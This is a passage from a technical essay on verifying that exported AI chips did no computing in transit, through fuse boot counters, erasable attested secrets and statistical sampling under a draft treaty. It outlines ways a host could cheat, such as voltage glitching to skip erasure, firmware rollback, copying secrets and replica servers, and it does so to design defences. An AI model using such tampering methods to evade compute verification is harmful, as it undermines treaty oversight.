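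One prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container and cost $8 in parts. Every minute it calculates a two-letter code from the time and a secret key. When its light sensor detects that the container is open, it erases the key within a few microseconds and freezes the time and the matching code on its display. A thief who opens the container at noon sees the code for noon, but can't calculate the code for six o'clock, when the inspector will open it. Each letter comes from a set of 13, so the thief has a 1 in 169 chance of guessing the code.

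#### An erasable secret on an AI chip

An AI chip could use the same principle:

1. At site A, the verifier generates a random 128-bit secret *S*, loads it into the chip and keeps a copy.
2. At every boot, before doing any work, the chip accepts one nonce *N*, returns MAC(*S*, *N*), erases *S* and confirms that it is gone.
3. At site B, the verifier boots the chip with a new nonce and compares the answer with its own calculation.

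The arrival check has to power the chip, which destroys the secret, so the chip answers once before erasing it. If the host boots the chip on the way, it also gets one answer, but to a nonce other than the verifier's. As with the Time Trap, the chip doesn't have to distinguish an inspector from an intruder. But the verifier gets only one attempt, so a loose cable at site B could destroy the proof.

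Restoring a lost secret is harder than removing a mark because the host doesn't know what to restore. To remove six boots from a record, the host needs a way to write to the memory, but it already knows the right number is 412. To restore *S*, it needs the same write access and must also find the right value among 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

But the host could copy the secret beforehand instead of guessing it. If the chip keeps *S* in ordinary flash, even encrypted, the host can restore it by rolling back the chip's state. An anti-evidence design therefore needs protected memory as much as a counter does.

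Fuses could hold the secret, but each trip would use up 128 of them, whereas a transit counter needs two steps. About half the bits of a random 128-bit number are 1s, so storing it would burn about 64 fuses, and erasing it completely would burn the rest. The chip could use fewer fuses by encrypting *S* in flash with a key derived from the fuse count, as Caliptra derives the keys that protect its ownership records. Burning one fuse would then change the key, and the chip could no longer decrypt *S*. But the secret would depend on the same fuse as the counter, so a host that stopped the fuse from burning would defeat both.

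The host could also copy *S* while the verifier is loading it. Los Alamos stresses that inspectors must send such secrets securely, and that anyone with physical access to a device may be able to read its keys. The verifier should therefore load *S* from its own machine over an encrypted connection.

An attacker could also try to prevent the erasure. Unlike a seal with a battery, which can monitor its surroundings and react at once, a chip in a crate can do nothing until it is powered, and the host would control the power. The host might disturb the voltage so that the chip skips the erasure, or load old firmware that doesn't include it, so the chip still needs a minimum firmware version.

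A small battery could keep *S* in memory that loses its contents without power, and a sensor could cut the power if someone opened the enclosure. But Johnston and colleagues concede that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a failed battery from tampering.

The main advantage of the secret *S* is that the verifier created it at site A, after the chip had left the factory. A host that obtained the chip's signing key from the factory could forge a count of 413, but it would still lack *S*. A twin chip with the same root secret would also lack *S*, if the host couldn't copy the memory that held it. However, if *S* is missing, the verifier can't tell whether the chip booted once or 60 times. A count of 414 would show that it booted once, which is more useful when a customs officer has switched on a server.

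Los Alamos rated two of its four prototypes as highly secure and the other two as medium to high, but these were the inventors' own ratings. A cautious verifier might use the secret alongside the counter.

### Extra boots with an innocent explanation

Chips can boot in transit without anybody cheating. A customs officer or a carrier may switch on a server to see whether it works.

Standby power could also raise the count without the AI cores running. Many servers keep a low supply on while they are off, so that administrators can start them remotely. If that supply also starts the chip's security processor, plugging in the server could raise the count. The manufacturer could avoid this by having the chip burn the fuse only when it is about to release the AI cores.

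Repairs are another cause. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need two or three replacements in three weeks. Chips in crates don't wear out as they do in use, but a rough road might break some. A technician who tests a suspect chip in transit adds at least one boot.

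An interrupted burn can make the count read sometimes as 413 and sometimes as 414. If the chip starts work only after at least two of a step's three copies read as 1, the raw fuse values can resolve the ambiguity. If only one copy of a step is burned, the chip stopped before it did any work.

#### Ten alarms in 10,000 chips

Suppose 0.1% of chips boot by accident on the way. A shipment of 10,000 chips would then produce

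10,000 × 0.001 = 10

false alarms on average. If the accidents were independent, the number would fall between 4 and 16 in about 96% of shipments. They probably wouldn't be independent, because H100s often share a server with seven others, and an officer who switches on that server sets off eight alarms at once. If every accident involved a whole server, more than a quarter of shipments would have no alarms at all, and a few would have dozens.

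A host that knew about the ten expected alarms could use ten chips and call the resulting alarms accidents, but it wouldn't gain much. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. Ten H100s running for three weeks could therefore perform about 1.8 × 10²². Their draft treaty requires states to report training runs above 10²², but it forbids new training runs only above 10²⁴, and further training of existing models only above 10²³. The verifier could leave a few alarms unexplained, but not a few hundred.

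A boot count of 414 isn't necessarily less serious than one of 419, because one extra boot can cover three weeks of continuous work. The running time is more informative than the boot count. If the chip also keeps a sealed usage record, a customs test should appear there as a session of a few minutes.

The verifier can then compare the session with the paperwork. Under the draft treaty's rules on notice and custody records, the host could declare planned tests in advance and log unplanned ones. A ten-minute session that matches a customs log needs little further attention. If the records don't explain a session, inspectors can examine the chip's package for tampering, check the crate's seal and any camera footage, and keep the chip out of service until they finish.

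Some cases will stay unresolved, especially when the chip no longer works on arrival. Johnston warned that "we're sorry that our forklift crashed into your seal" is a tempting excuse for a country that wants to hide occasional cheating or a failed attack. The parties could agree beforehand on how many unexplained chips are tolerable and what happens above that number, such as a check of the whole shipment. They could also count unexplained chips across shipments, since a host that repeatedly reports accidents to the same kind of crate should get less leeway.

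### How many chips to check

The verifier may not have time to take custody of all 10,000 chips one by one. If a fraction *q* of them ran in transit, and it checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With 5% used and 60 checked, that gives 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

The 5% figure is close to what a serious violation would require. By Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, a host would need about 560 H100s, or 5.6% of the shipment, to perform 10²⁴ operations in three weeks. It would need only 56 chips to reach the lower limit for further training of an existing model, and the verifier would then have to check about 530 chips for a 95% chance of finding one of them.

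If 0.1% of chips boot by accident, a sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them and, if the accidents are independent, less than a 0.2% chance of including two or more. The verifier could treat one alarm as a reason to check more chips and two alarms from different servers as strong evidence of cheating. It shouldn't wait for a second alarm before acting, because a sample of 60 would contain two or more used chips only about 81% of the time.

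#### When a check can miss

The formula assumes that each check always recognises a used chip. If it does so only with probability *d*, the chance becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *dq*)ⁿ.

| Chance that a check recognises a used chip | Detection with 60 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 75% | 90% | 79 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |

These figures are for a shipment in which the host used 5% of the chips. If a check works only half the time, roughly twice as many are needed. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) finds the same pattern for inspectors searching for small hidden clusters. They would need 24,112 inspections a year to have a 95% chance of finding, within two years, one of the 16-chip sites behind a run of 10²⁵ operations, if every visit to the right place succeeded. If half did, they would need 48,224. For sites of 2,048 chips, the number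 rises more than fourfold, from 329 to 1,525, because a run needs only one or two sites of that size and inspectors may have to return to places they have already visited.

More checks help only if the misses are independent. If the host can stop the fuses from burning on every chip it used, or has all those chips' signing keys, *d* is zero, and the verifier could check all 10,000 chips and find nothing.

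#### Choosing the sample

The verifier should draw the serial numbers only after it has custody of the whole shipment, so that the host cannot learn which chips were chosen while it can still swap them.

Serial numbers alone aren't enough. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China and set up non-working replicas, with the right labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to see. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming them with a cryptographic reply from a powered-on chip. At site B, inspectors could compare the labels on all 10,000 chips with the departure list and run the full check on the sample.

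A chip is not connected to a network during shipping, so location checks based on response times reveal little. They can't replace the boot count, which is supposed to cover this period.

A host could spread its cheating over several shipments. Shavit raises a similar problem, in which several chip owners each contribute a few chips to one training run, and proposes treating them all as one large owner. Suppose the host takes 56 chips from each of ten shipments of 10,000. A verifier that checks 60 chips in only one of those shipments has about a 28% chance of finding a used one. If it checks 60 chips in every shipment, the chance rises to about 97%.

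The workload looks manageable. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year if owners bring the chips to a central place. At that rate, a sample of 60 would take one person about three weeks, and the whole shipment would take ten people one year. The rate is assumed for planning, not measured, and the arrival check has more steps than the check Shavit describes. For comparison, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that in 2019 and 2020 the International Atomic Energy Agency verified that 25,000 seals were intact.

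The verifier could also read the counts of all 10,000 chips when the operator first starts them in the monitored hall, and do the hands-on check only on the sample. Reading a count takes seconds, but the chips would be in the host's servers, where a relay is harder to rule out.

### What a count of 413 proves

If a chip passes, the verifier can conclude that this particular chip did no work between the moment its power went off at site A and the moment the verifier started it at site B. The conclusion rests on several assumptions:

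- The counting code ran at every boot. Every signed release at or above the minimum version has to count correctly, and the host must not have been able to make the chip skip the code.
- Each counted boot burned a fuse, and nobody could reverse the burn.
- The chip's signing key and root secret stayed secret, and no other chip has the same ones.
- The host didn't know the arrival nonce before it handed over the chip.
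- The verifier saw the power go off at site A and controlled the first boot at site B.

A pass proves nothing about chips the verifier didn't check. If a sample of 60 is clean, the host is unlikely to have used 500 of the 10,000 chips, but it could easily have used 20. A pass also doesn't rule out a training run on other hardware that the host never declared.

The verifier can confirm the last assumption from its own notes and protect the nonce by generating it late. The other assumptions depend on the manufacturer's work and on what the host could do in private.

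Shavit accepts that somebody with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but expects most such attacks to damage the chip in ways that an inspector would notice. That is a good reason to examine the chip's package as well as its attestation report. But attacks that need only software, like the one that recovered the root secret of AMD's Milan processors, might leave no marks on the package.

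Harack and colleagues consider all verification tools imperfect and recommend combining tools with different weaknesses. For a chip in transit, the check pairs naturally with a seal on the crate and cameras in the warehouse, because a stolen signing key would not help an attacker get past either. But the seal adds very little if it is a kind that Johnston's team could open and reclose in 43 seconds.
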